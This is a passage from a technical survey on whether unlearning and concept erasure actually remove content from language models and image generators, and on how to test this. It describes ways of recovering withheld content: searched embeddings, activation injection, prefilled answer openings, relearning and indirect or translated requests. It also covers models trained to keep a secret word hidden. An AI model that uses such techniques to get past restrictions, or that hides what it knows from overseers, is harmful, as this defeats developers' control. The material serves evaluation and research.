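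Qian and colleagues also found that models could regain much of the forgotten knowledge, and that multi-step questions often revealed more of it than one-step questions.

### When other facts imply it

Better unlearning of Marren's birthplace would not remove the fact about Anton, and forgetting doesn't reliably spread to related facts. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a model forget five facts about each of 20 invented authors, without targeting five other facts about the same authors. The average probability of the correct answer started near 1 for both sets and for facts about other authors. It fell to 0.31 for the targeted facts, 0.62 for the untargeted facts about the same authors, and 0.66 for facts about other authors. Most of the drop for the untargeted facts was therefore general damage that also affected facts about other authors.

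Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter goal. Let K be the facts a model knew, U the facts it has forgotten, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The model has *deeply unlearned* a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts. For example, a model that forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross must not keep both that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.

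They tested this on 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require a model to forget more than ten facts. For each target, they found minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction of it, then measured how much of such a set each method removed and how many of the other facts it kept. None of the four methods reached 80% on both measures with any of the four models. The best result kept only 77% of the other facts. Facts similar to the target were lost most often. On the two larger models, gradient ascent (training that lowers the probability of the target answer) kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

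A developer can reduce the damage by choosing carefully which supporting facts to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that they are siblings can still work it out from the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. Their method works like this:

1. It searches the model's answers and activations for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny.
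2. It discards chains that don't actually imply the target, and facts that the model doesn't know.
3. It finds a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain. The cost of each fact is the model's confidence in it, so the method prefers to remove facts that the model holds weakly.

Removing any one fact from a chain breaks it, so many of the related facts can be kept. But Ron and Ginny Weasley share two parents and five other brothers, and each of those seven relatives provides a separate chain for inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Hiding that fact therefore requires removing at least seven related facts.

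Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 Harry Potter facts, chosen because they had the most supporting chains. These are the results for one unlearning method, which also trains on examples of what to keep:

| Model | Facts to forget | Score for breaking chains | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
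| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the cut is the best choice because it breaks nearly as many chains as removing everything and does much less damage. On Gemma, it spares most nearby knowledge but leaves many chains usable. High scores for breaking chains can be misleading, since a model that gets everything wrong has also broken every chain. When two simpler methods were used to remove all the supporting facts, Gemma got a perfect score for breaking chains but answered no questions correctly on a general reasoning test.

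### Forgetting a fact while holding its neighbours in place

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their benchmark treats facts as links in a knowledge graph, and their method, NEDS, lowers the probability of the target answer while it keeps training the model on up to ten closely related facts. In symbols, it minimizes

L = L_forget(target) + λ Σ L_keep(neighbour)

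The neighbours work as anchors that should stop the forgetting from spreading. Training uses only direct questions, while the test adds paraphrases, reversed questions, and chains of two or three steps. For Llama 3 8B, the forgetting scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher means that less of the right answer appeared:

| Method | Forgotten, direct questions | Forgotten, chained questions | Distant facts kept |
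|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

After NPO, an older method, residual access to the withheld facts was 39% for direct questions and 67% for chained ones. After NEDS, it was near zero for both, although NEDS training included no chained questions. This suggests that a restriction can extend beyond the kinds of questions it was trained on.

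NEDS damages other knowledge more than the last column shows. The "distant facts" in that column are all more than three steps from the target in the graph, so they exclude the neighbours that NEDS is supposed to protect. On RWKU, a separate benchmark that does test neighbours, accuracy on them fell from 90.7% to 57.7%, while the comparable methods stayed above 80%. Dahal and colleagues attribute this drop to neighbours that are closely entangled with the targets. However, the examples to keep in that experiment came from general tests instead of the graph, so NEDS probably lacked its anchors.

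NEDS also probably does not remove the facts. Llama's written answers to direct questions were scored as showing complete forgetting, but the model still gave the words of the right answers an average probability of 0.79, down from 0.94.

### When training contained only hints

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third shows which is correct. Each example gave only one distance, so the model had to combine examples to locate the city.

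Asked to name the unknown cities, the models were right 56% of the time without any written reasoning. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The food question has the same structure as the one about Marren's currency, except that here no document had stated the intermediate fact. Models that were given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, instead of being trained on them, essentially failed, so the trained models had probably worked out the cities during training.

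This took about 5,000 examples per city, all in a similar form. Hints about a real author would be fewer and mixed with irrelevant text. The models were also unreliable on harder puzzles, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to do this in safety-relevant situations. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though, and current models are far stronger than both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models have a related ability to use facts stated earlier in training to make inferences about later examples.

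These experiments show that a model may still learn a fact after every sentence that states it is deleted from its training data. None of the models had an output restriction, so the experiments don't show that hints can undo one.

### How far should a restriction extend?

Whether deducing Marren's birthplace from Anton's counts as a failure depends on the restriction's purpose. If the model is meant to behave as if it had never seen Marren's biography, the deduction is not a failure, because a model retrained without the biography could make it too. If the restriction is meant to keep users from learning where she was born, the deduction is as bad as a direct answer.

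*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) offers a test that helps to draw the line. If the answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

If Marren had been born in Malmö, Anton would have been born there too, so Anton's birthplace must also be withheld. Norway would still use the krone, so that fact can stay. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) similarly says that a model asked to forget Benedetto Varchi's birth in Florence should keep everything else it knows about Florence.

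Applying the test strictly would still remove too much, including Anton's birthplace, which he may want the model to know, and the interviews about mountains and rain. Long lists of facts to forget are also risky. When Kim and colleagues included facts that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without them. Removing a small set of facts seems worthwhile when only a few support the target, but for a fact as well connected as the Weasleys' family ties, the developer probably has to accept that some deductions will remain possible.

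The remedy depends on which of the four views is right. If restrictions are tied to names, the developer has to restrict each supporting fact separately, and a minimum cut is a sensible way to choose which ones. If restrictions act on concepts, the developer should intervene where the model has worked out "Bergen" as an intermediate step. This could cover both the currency question and the deduction from Anton, provided it doesn't suppress "Bergen" in questions about other people. If restrictions extend only as far as their training examples, those examples should include chained and elimination questions about Marren, along with ordinary questions about Norway that the model should answer.

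An output check works less well here than it does for pictures of Mario. It can block "Bergen" in an answer about Marren, but the answer "Norwegian kroner" doesn't state the withheld fact, and neither does a true statement about Anton. The check would have to detect what each answer implies. If the user asks about Marren's family on Monday and Anton's birthplace on Tuesday, it would also have to evaluate the two answers together.

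## Is the withheld content removed or only left unsaid?

Suppose a developer trains a model to withhold Odile Marren's birthplace, and the model now answers "I'm not sure" when asked. Training may have removed the fact from the weights, or it may have only taught the model not to state it. Either way, the model could give the same answer to every named request.

The output of image generators is just as ambiguous. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a generator prompted with random letters still tends to draw a coherent picture of something. So a generator that responds to "dog" with a meadow may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it for that prompt. If a description still produces a dog, as often happens after concept erasure, the generator evidently kept the ability, but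 if nothing in the test produces one, either explanation remains possible.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) produced both outcomes in a network small enough to trace. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the other 15. Their score measures how well the output for B separates inputs that contain B from inputs that don't (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

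When training could change only the output stage, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring only the constant added to B's output raised it to 0.82, so the signal was still present but below the output's threshold. When training could also change the compression stage at the same rate, the same repair left the score at 0.50. A simple classifier given the four hidden numbers did hardly better than chance, though more flexible ones still found traces of B.

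They also tried a cruder repair that made the output for B much larger, but it responded more strongly to inputs without B, so it hadn't recovered the feature. Tests of erased models also need to check the response to inputs that lack the erased content.

### Steering around a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways to erase a concept from an image generator. *Guidance-based avoidance* redirects the generator when a prompt asks for the target concept, but may leave its ability to draw that concept intact. *Destruction-based removal* makes pictures of the target unlikely for any input, so the generator draws the closest thing it can still produce.

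To tell these apart, they erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and ran several tests. One searched for a text embedding that would make the erased generator draw the target. In another, the original generator carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased generator finished the picture. These are the shares of pictures in which a classifier found the target or, in the last column, an unrelated concept that the prompt asked for:

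| Method | Target, by name | Target, searched embedding | Target, finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

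All seven methods would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only the target's name. But UCE and ESD-x, which edit only the layers that take the prompt as input, left most of the ability to generate the target in place. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the generator to make pictures of the target less likely, looks most like actual removal. ESD-u, which edits the other layers, falls in between.

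Gradient ascent also badly damaged the generator, which drew unrelated concepts only 52% of the time. Some of the method's success may just come from the generator getting worse at drawing in general.

The searched embedding has the opposite problem, because the search can add content the generator lacked. Researchers first developed this kind of search to teach generators new subjects, such as a particular person's cat, from a few photographs, so some of UCE's 71% could come from the search itself. Running the same search on a generator that had never seen the target would show how much.

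Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute. When the original generator ran for ten steps instead of five, the target appeared in 21% of STEREO's pictures. The task-vector method resisted the search, but its generator could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night*.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervened on the activations themselves. For cats, their audit works like this:

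1. It runs the original and the erased generator on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, and splits the activations into features.
2. It picks a few dozen features that respond to cats in the original generator and respond much less after erasure.
3. While the erased generator draws new scenes, the audit adds the original generator's cat values for those features to its activations. As a control, it adds the same values to randomly chosen features.

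Across six erasure methods, cats came back in 10% to 81% of the test pictures. Bicycles came back in at least 81% with all five methods that could be audited. Pikachu never exceeded 25%, and Monet's style didn't come back at all. The random features usually did nothing. (These figures are a little generous, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit and their main results give the better one for each case. Some of the pictures also showed only the target's textures or parts.)

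The cat values come from the original generator, so if a cat reappears, the erased generator may have kept the ability to draw cats, or it may have built the cat from the information the audit supplied. The zero for Monet is also inconclusive, because it applies to one set of features at the strengths tested, and another set might have worked.

### Models trained to keep a word secret

With language models, researchers can plant a secret and know it is there. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one word, such as "smile", but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word didn't appear in the training conversations, so the model had to work it out from the hints.

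Cywiński and colleagues then tried to recover the words. Two of their methods read the activations at a late layer. The *logit lens* treats those activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off which words they would make likely. A *sparse autoencoder* splits them into features, and the most active features supply the guesses. Each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Models whose word it recovered at least once |
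|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| More elaborate questions | 17.5% |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five guesses | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five guesses | 55% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

Asking for the word never recovered it, although every model evidently had it. Another form of prompting, used after a few rounds of the game, recovered it 70% of the time. The most successful method, at 95%, didn't need the activations: another model read the hints and guessed the word. The game is meant to work this way, so the 95% isn't a failure of the restriction.

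The figures for the activations were too high. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) explain that an earlier version of the training contained only the game, which biased the activations towards the secret word. They trained new models with at least ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in. Reading the activations still helped another model guess the word while the secret-keeper was giving hints, but it mostly didn't help when somebody asked for the word directly, because the secret-keeper can decline without retrieving the word. A probe can therefore miss content that the model has but isn't using at that moment.

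Newer tools have similar weaknesses. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that ranked the secret word in its top four candidates for 17 of 21 such models, and first for 12. However, the method relies on activity that appears only after fine-tuning, which is the kind of trace that the extra chat should reduce. Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about a second model's activations. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), training it on the activations of secret-word models can leave it unable to detect the concept it should report.

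### Looking for facts after unlearning

The secret-word models had to use their knowledge of the word to hint at it. Unlearning should remove that kind of knowledge, but two studies from September 2026 reach different conclusions about whether it does.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder to answer questions by reading a model's inner layers. One question was what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. After three unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoder, reading a layer near the end, gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three models.

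They also prove that this is possible in principle. A language model's last step turns its activations h into a score for every word, W h + b. Suppose there is a direction v for which

W v = λ (1, 1, …, 1)

Moving the activations along v then adds the same λ to every word's score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same. The activations could encode the year along v without affecting what the model writes. The proof doesn't show that any real unlearning method works this way.

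The experiment is less conclusive than the example suggests. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the decoder on 80% of the questions that the model should have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%. In their data on invented authors, 400 questions cover only 20 people, so the decoder had probably been trained on other questions about the same authors. Training a decoder on a model that never saw those authors would show how much of the recovery comes from the decoder's own training.

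With the existing methods, the models' score on ordinary answers about the authors fell from 26.7 to between 15.6 and 22.4. If the reference score is zero, the models kept 58% to 84% of their access, so much of the "hidden" knowledge of these facts still appeared in their answers.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a technique for questioning suspects, in which an examiner mixes the true detail of a crime with plausible false ones and watches for a stronger reaction. The version for models uses multiple-choice questions. It takes questions the model answers correctly and averages the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. This gives a direction w. For a new question, each option j with activations x_j gets the score

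r_j = x_j · w

and the option with the highest score is the one the model "recognizes".

When Dingeto trained a model to hide answers it knew, the test still picked the right option 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. After unlearning with RMU, recognition on the targeted subject fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge is gone. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who included RMU in some of their experiments, conclude that the knowledge remains.

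Both sets of results could be right. RMU disrupts a model's activations, so the model may no longer mark any option as correct, but a decoder can still be trained to read the disrupted activations. The relearning test by Suslik and colleagues also suggests that much of the knowledge survives RMU. Dingeto accepts that light retraining can restore knowledge, and warns that a model can be trained to evade the test.

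Supplying the start of an answer is sometimes enough to recover withheld content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested an unlearned model on questions such as the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. When the researchers supplied the usual opening of the answer, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the phrasing and left the name largely intact. Restrictions in released models can also leave knowledge in place. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese models trained to withhold political topics occasionally answer correctly.

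### Telling a model not to mention something

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) looks for a similar effect in language models. It studies instructions in the prompt, so its results bear on learned restrictions only by analogy.

They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes, such as an arctic environment, with different instructions about a concept. The study covered 17 concepts and 136 scenes, and measured how close each text was in meaning to the concept:

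| Instruction | Texts that name the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include it | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Don't mention it | 0% | 0.284 |
| Don't mention something else | 12.3% | 0.299 |

In matched pairs, the ban raised similarity by 0.012 compared with no instruction, an effect size (d) of 0.23. If the differences follow a bell curve, the text written under the ban had the higher similarity in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

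An effect this small is weak evidence, especially since it disappears in another comparison. Texts written under a ban on the concept were slightly further from it (by 0.0115) than texts written under a ban on something else, so perhaps any ban shifts the text a little. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because 12.3% of the texts in the second group name the concept, which raises their similarity to it.

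The analysis may also have contributed to the zero in the table. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban, and they report on 375 texts under the ban but 408 with no instruction. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the true rate under the ban was about 8%, barely lower than the rate with no instruction.

Probes also detected a much stronger signal for the concept in the activations under the ban than without any instruction. This is expected when the prompt contains the words "white bear", but it also happened when the ban only described the animal, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". That result supports a premise of the second view, that a description can activate the concept it describes. However, the signal was generally strongest when the model was asked for the concept, so the study didn't find a white bear effect in the full psychological sense.

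Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared three ways of keeping words out of a model's text. They used the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on the card. With 194 Italian cards, they either told the model the rule, blocked the forbidden words as it wrote, or steered its activations away from the forbidden concepts. People then tried to guess the word from a sample of the descriptions. The first column of figures is for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, which kept to the rule on 34% of cards when nothing restrained it:

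| Restriction | Descriptions that kept to the rule | Words that people guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 91.2% | 23.4% |
| Blocked words | 98.5% | 38.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 31.0% |

Blocking the words gave the best results on both measures. The model still had the associations behind the forbidden words and found other ways to express them. Candussio and colleagues think steering also preserves these associations, since the descriptions remained informative. But 44% of the steered descriptions used a forbidden word, which presumably made them easier to guess from. The guessing samples were also small. The percentages match 15 correct guesses out of 64, 24 out of 63 and 9 out of 29, so the order could be due to chance.

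### What a hidden copy means for leaks

Finding the target inside a model shows that a leak is possible, but not how often ordinary requests will cause one. UCE was the easiest method to undo with a searched embedding. In EMMA's tests on the same generator, however, long descriptions gave less access to objects after UCE than after ESD. The two studies used different objects, so the comparison is rough, but the method that leaves the most hidden content in a model isn't necessarily the one that leaks the most to people who type descriptions.

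Some restrictions depend on the model retaining a representation of the withheld content. On the second view, a model has to recognize Mario before it can decline to draw him. If training destroyed its representation of Mario but left those of moustaches and caps intact, the model might assemble him from the parts without recognizing the result. So if a probe finds a representation of Mario in a model that refuses to draw him, that representation may be part of what makes the refusal work.

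Whether keeping a copy of the content is a fault depends on the purpose of the restriction. OpenAI wanted its coding agent to stop bringing up goblins, which doesn't require the model to forget what a goblin is. A restriction meant only to govern what a model says can work as intended even if every probe finds the content. But a person who asks a company to delete their birthplace wants the content removed, and so does a developer who is about to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model or edit its activations, which makes it fairly easy to recover a fact that the model merely leaves unsaid.

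## How to test whether a restriction generalizes

Looking for hidden copies requires access to a model's internals. To find out how far a restriction reaches, testers need only a set of requests, a way to judge the outputs, and a copy of the model from before the restriction. With Mario as the target, a test could go like this:

1. *State what the model must withhold.* Testers should label borderline cases before they see any results, such as a Mario toy on a shelf or a moustached plumber in a green cap. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that an awkward picture doesn't count. They should also say whether they want refusal or forgetting, since a polite refusal is a success for one and a failure for the other.
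2. *Write requests of every type,* from the name to chains of facts and other languages. A restriction can hold for six types and fail on the seventh. None of the requests should come from the restriction's own training data, and people should check that each one really picks out Mario.
3. *Run the requests on the original model first.* If a request never produced Mario, his absence after the restriction is not evidence that the restriction works.
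4. *Judge the outputs, not the requests.* A harmless-looking prompt may produce Mario, and a description of him may produce somebody else. The judge shouldn't know which model or which type of request an output came from.
5. *Include similar things that the model should still produce.* Without them, a broken model that draws only grey fog gets a perfect score.
6. *Report each request type and the worst one,* not only an average. A user who wants Mario will keep using whichever type works.

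In step 3, testers should choose the prompts with one set of pictures and measure the original model with another. Otherwise, the original model's score can be inflated. Suppose each prompt produces Mario in half of the original model's pictures, and testers keep only the prompts that produced him on the first try. If they use those same pictures to score the original model, it will score 100%. A "restricted" model that hasn't changed at all would then score about 50% on new pictures, and the restriction would seem to have removed half of the access to Mario.

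Researchers can also set a minimum for the original score, so that they test a restriction only where there was something to remove. When Skow and colleagues looked for the language in which each restriction was weakest, they considered only languages in which the original model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 higher than the reference model did.

For step 5, the similar things may not be the ones a person would think of. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the 100 dictionary words whose embeddings were closest to each target's. For Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, these words included "banana" and "lemon". The original generator drew a banana in 8 of 10 pictures. After Pikachu was erased, it drew one in only 2 of 10 with the ESD erasure method and 1 of 10 with Receler.

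HUB also tests whether a model still draws the other things in a prompt after a concept is erased. If a prompt puts Pikachu under a tree with an umbrella, the tree and the umbrella should still appear without him. The original model is a poor baseline for this test because an erased model can score higher. For characters, the original drew 56.6% of the other things in the prompt, while one of the erased models drew 61.3%, perhaps because it no longer had to fit the character in.

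### Comparing methods after equal forgetting

Longer training usually makes a model forget more, both on the requests it trained on and elsewhere. A comparison of two methods can therefore turn into a comparison of two stopping points. In this invented example, a single unlearning method saves a copy of the model at three points:

| Updates | Removed, training language | Removed, other languages | Other facts kept |
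|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 45% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 68% | 92% |
| 200 | 100% | 85% | 74% |

The first and last copies use the same method, but if they were labelled "method A" and "method B", B would seem to generalize much better and A would seem much more specific.

Skow and colleagues avoid this by stopping every method at about the same amount of forgetting. They save copies of the model at short intervals and calculate removal (one minus residual access) for each language used in the unlearning. They choose the first copy whose removal averages at least 95% across those languages and is at least 90% in each. They measure access in the other languages only after choosing this copy.

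The second condition matters because removal can exceed 100%. Removal of 110%, 100% and 75% in three languages averages 95%, even though a quarter of the access remains in the third. Taking the *first* copy that passes also matters, because further training could damage the model unnecessarily. Without this rule, they warn, a method can look effective because the model has forgotten too much and produces gibberish, or seem to do little damage because the model has barely forgotten anything.

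The match isn't exact, because methods pass the threshold by different amounts. RMU removed slightly more than SimNPO in the training language. That difference can't explain why RMU leaked more in other languages, because removing more should lead to less leakage.

HUB doesn't match methods in this way, and its results for ten cartoon and game characters show why that is a problem. These are the results for five of its seven methods, on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

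| Method | Pictures with the target | Nearby things drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| CA | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 38.3% |
| Receler | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| ESD | 4.7% | 32.9% |

CA looks the most specific, but it left about half of the access to the target, so we can't tell whether a stronger application of CA would still spare the bananas. The other four methods all ended between 2.6% and 5.0%, which is close enough for a fair comparison. Of those four, UCE did by far the least damage.

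Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, build the stopping rule into the training itself. Their method minimizes the model's loss on the data it should keep, subject to a minimum loss on the data it should forget:

minimize L_keep subject to L_forget ≥ α

The weight on forgetting grows while L_forget is below α, and can fall to zero once L_forget stays above it. Other methods usually fix the balance between forgetting and retention, but the right balance depends on the dataset, the model and the amount to forget. Choi and colleagues also tune the methods they compare so that their levels of forgetting match.

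Two methods can produce equal forgetting on one measure but not on another. A model can stop writing an answer and still give it a high probability, as happened with NEDS. Testers who want to compare leaks in written answers should therefore match the methods on how much forgetting those answers show.

### How judges go wrong

Automatic judges make enough mistakes to change a result. GPT-4V, for example, was right on only 82.5% of the pictures that He and colleagues used to test it. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, it would mislabel about nine of 50 pictures as leaks even if the model being tested never drew the character.

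The wording of the judge's question affects its accuracy. The 82.5% came from asking whether a picture contained any copyrighted character, and if so which one. When the question named the character to look for, accuracy fell to 69%, and the two other judges tested also got worse. The name may lead a judge to report the character when it isn't there, which would be another reason not to show the judge the request.

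How much an error matters depends on its direction. Let s be the share of real targets that the judge detects, and f the share of other outputs that it wrongly counts as the target. Then

observed rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Suppose the judge flags 80% of answers that leak (s) and 15% of answers that don't (f). If a model leaks on 2% of named requests and 12% of descriptions, the judge will flag 16.3% and 22.8%. The true rate for descriptions is six times the rate for names, but the judge's errors reduce the reported ratio to 1.4.

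The judge's errors can also create a false gap between named requests and descriptions. Suppose the true rate is 10% for both, but the descriptions produce many moustached plumbers who aren't Mario. The judge detects 80% of the real Marios in both cases, but it wrongly counts 20% of the non-Marios from descriptions and 5% of those from named requests. It will report 26% for descriptions and 12.5% for names, although the restriction works equally well on both.

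Judge errors affect residual access less than they affect raw leak rates. If s and f are the same for the original, restricted and reference models, f cancels when we subtract the reference score, and s − f cancels when we divide. R is then correct on average even with a mediocre judge. But testers have to run the same judge on the reference model's outputs, because f doesn't cancel if they assume a reference score of zero.

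A judge's error rates may well change between models. Wei and colleagues tried three classifiers for EMMA. One matched the human labels perfectly on the original generator's pictures, but its overlap with those labels averaged only 0.37 on pictures from erased generators. The classifier they chose, with the overlap of 0.68 mentioned earlier, was slightly worse on the original pictures but much better on the erased ones. Testers should therefore check a judge by hand on the restricted model's outputs, including some from every request type.

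The most accurate judge can depend on the type of target. HUB's judge is a model that first receives three pictures of the target from the original generator. One model was right on 83.2% of characters and 82.5% of art styles, while another was right on 85.1% of characters and 76.1% of art styles.

Text is somewhat easier to judge. Vasisht and colleagues detected abstention in SELECT by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This wrongly counted 13.1% of real answers as abstentions, partly because a model may start with a refusal and then answer. Adding a rule based on reply length cut that to 8.8% but missed slightly more abstentions. The combined method classified 93.8% of 934 replies correctly.

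A false positive here hides a leak, because the detector records a refusal when the model has answered. If the detector's error rates were the same for questions about rivers and questions about the Nile, the formula implies that the true drop between them was slightly larger than SELECT's 19 points.

Partial answers are harder. Skow and colleagues had a language model judge how much of each forgotten fact an answer revealed, and compared its verdicts with a person's on 192 facts. The judge found full disclosure 4.1 percentage points less often than the person did, which could be chance. It found disclosure of any kind 11.4 points less often, which probably isn't. A judge like this would hide part of a gap if indirect questions tend to draw out partial answers. (Half of the answers in the check were ones on which two automatic judges had disagreed, so they may have been harder than usual.)

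### What existing benchmarks cover

No existing benchmark covers every request type. The rows on EraseBench and SEE below are based on the EMMA paper's comparison of earlier benchmarks for image generators. SELECT is for language models.

| Benchmark | Targets | Requests without the name | Similar things to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 206 objects, celebrities, styles, logos and unsafe categories | Synonyms, short and long descriptions | 5 per target |
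| HUB | 33 characters, celebrities, styles and unsafe categories | None | 100 words per target |
| EraseBench | Fewer than 60 objects, styles and unsafe categories | Synonyms of a few words | Yes, chosen by their relation to the target |
| SEE | 79 objects | None | Yes, from a hierarchy |
| SELECT | 394 concepts and 156 combinations | Narrower concepts | Siblings and broader concepts |

HUB has by far the most prompts, at 16,000 per target. A language model wrote most of them by listing attributes of the target and then using random combinations of up to three. Moon and colleagues point out that users refer to things in many ways, including synonyms, but Wei and colleagues class all of HUB's prompts as naming the target. If they are right, HUB would barely test whether a restriction holds when a user describes the target without naming it, as in "videogame, plumber".

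EraseBench includes indirect requests, but only short ones, such as "boxing" for "fight". SEE uses hierarchies such as vehicle, car and red car. These are suitable for testing whether a restriction on a concept also covers its descendants, but only when the concept already has a hierarchy, as everyday objects do. Mario mostly lacks one.

Wei and colleagues designed their comparison to show what EMMA adds, and it has no column for languages. HUB would do better in such a column, because it translates 1,000 prompts per target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. This is still a mild test, since all five languages use the Latin alphabet and "Pikachu" is spelled the same in each.

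It still found one leak. CA left 3.5% of the access to celebrities in English and 19% in translation, even though their names hardly change in these languages either. None of the other six methods showed a similar rise. So for CA, the words around a name seem to matter as well as the name.

Testing different methods with the same software would also make their results easier to compare. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) offer a library with twelve erasure techniques and nine measures. They report that a common test reveals trade-offs between accuracy and picture quality that inconsistent testing had hidden. Their public leaderboard compares the techniques on only one category of unsuitable images, so it doesn't show how they would perform on characters or logos.

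For now, a developer probably has to combine these benchmarks, taking descriptions from EMMA, neighbours and translations from HUB, and narrower concepts from SELECT. The developer probably also has to write the chains of facts by hand.

### A worked example

Here is the whole test with invented numbers. A developer has erased Mario from an image generator, and testers write 50 prompts of each of seven types. Each model draws one picture per prompt, and people check all of the pictures. The reference generator has never seen Mario. These are the numbers of pictures that show him:

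| Request type | Original | Restricted | Reference | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Alias | 30 | 3 | 0 | 10% |
| Short description | 40 | 14 | 1 | 33% |
| Long description | 35 | 18 | 5 | 43% |
| Related concept | 28 | 14 | 0 | 50% |
| Chain of facts | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Other language or script | 32 | 8 | 0 | 25% |
| All 350 prompts | 215 | 59 | 6 | 25% |

If the testers had used only prompts that name Mario, the restriction would have looked perfect. The overall figure of 25% is less misleading but still incomplete, since the model keeps half of its access when a prompt mentions something related to Mario. It also depends on the mix of prompts, and would have been much lower for the same model if the testers had written 500 prompts that name him.

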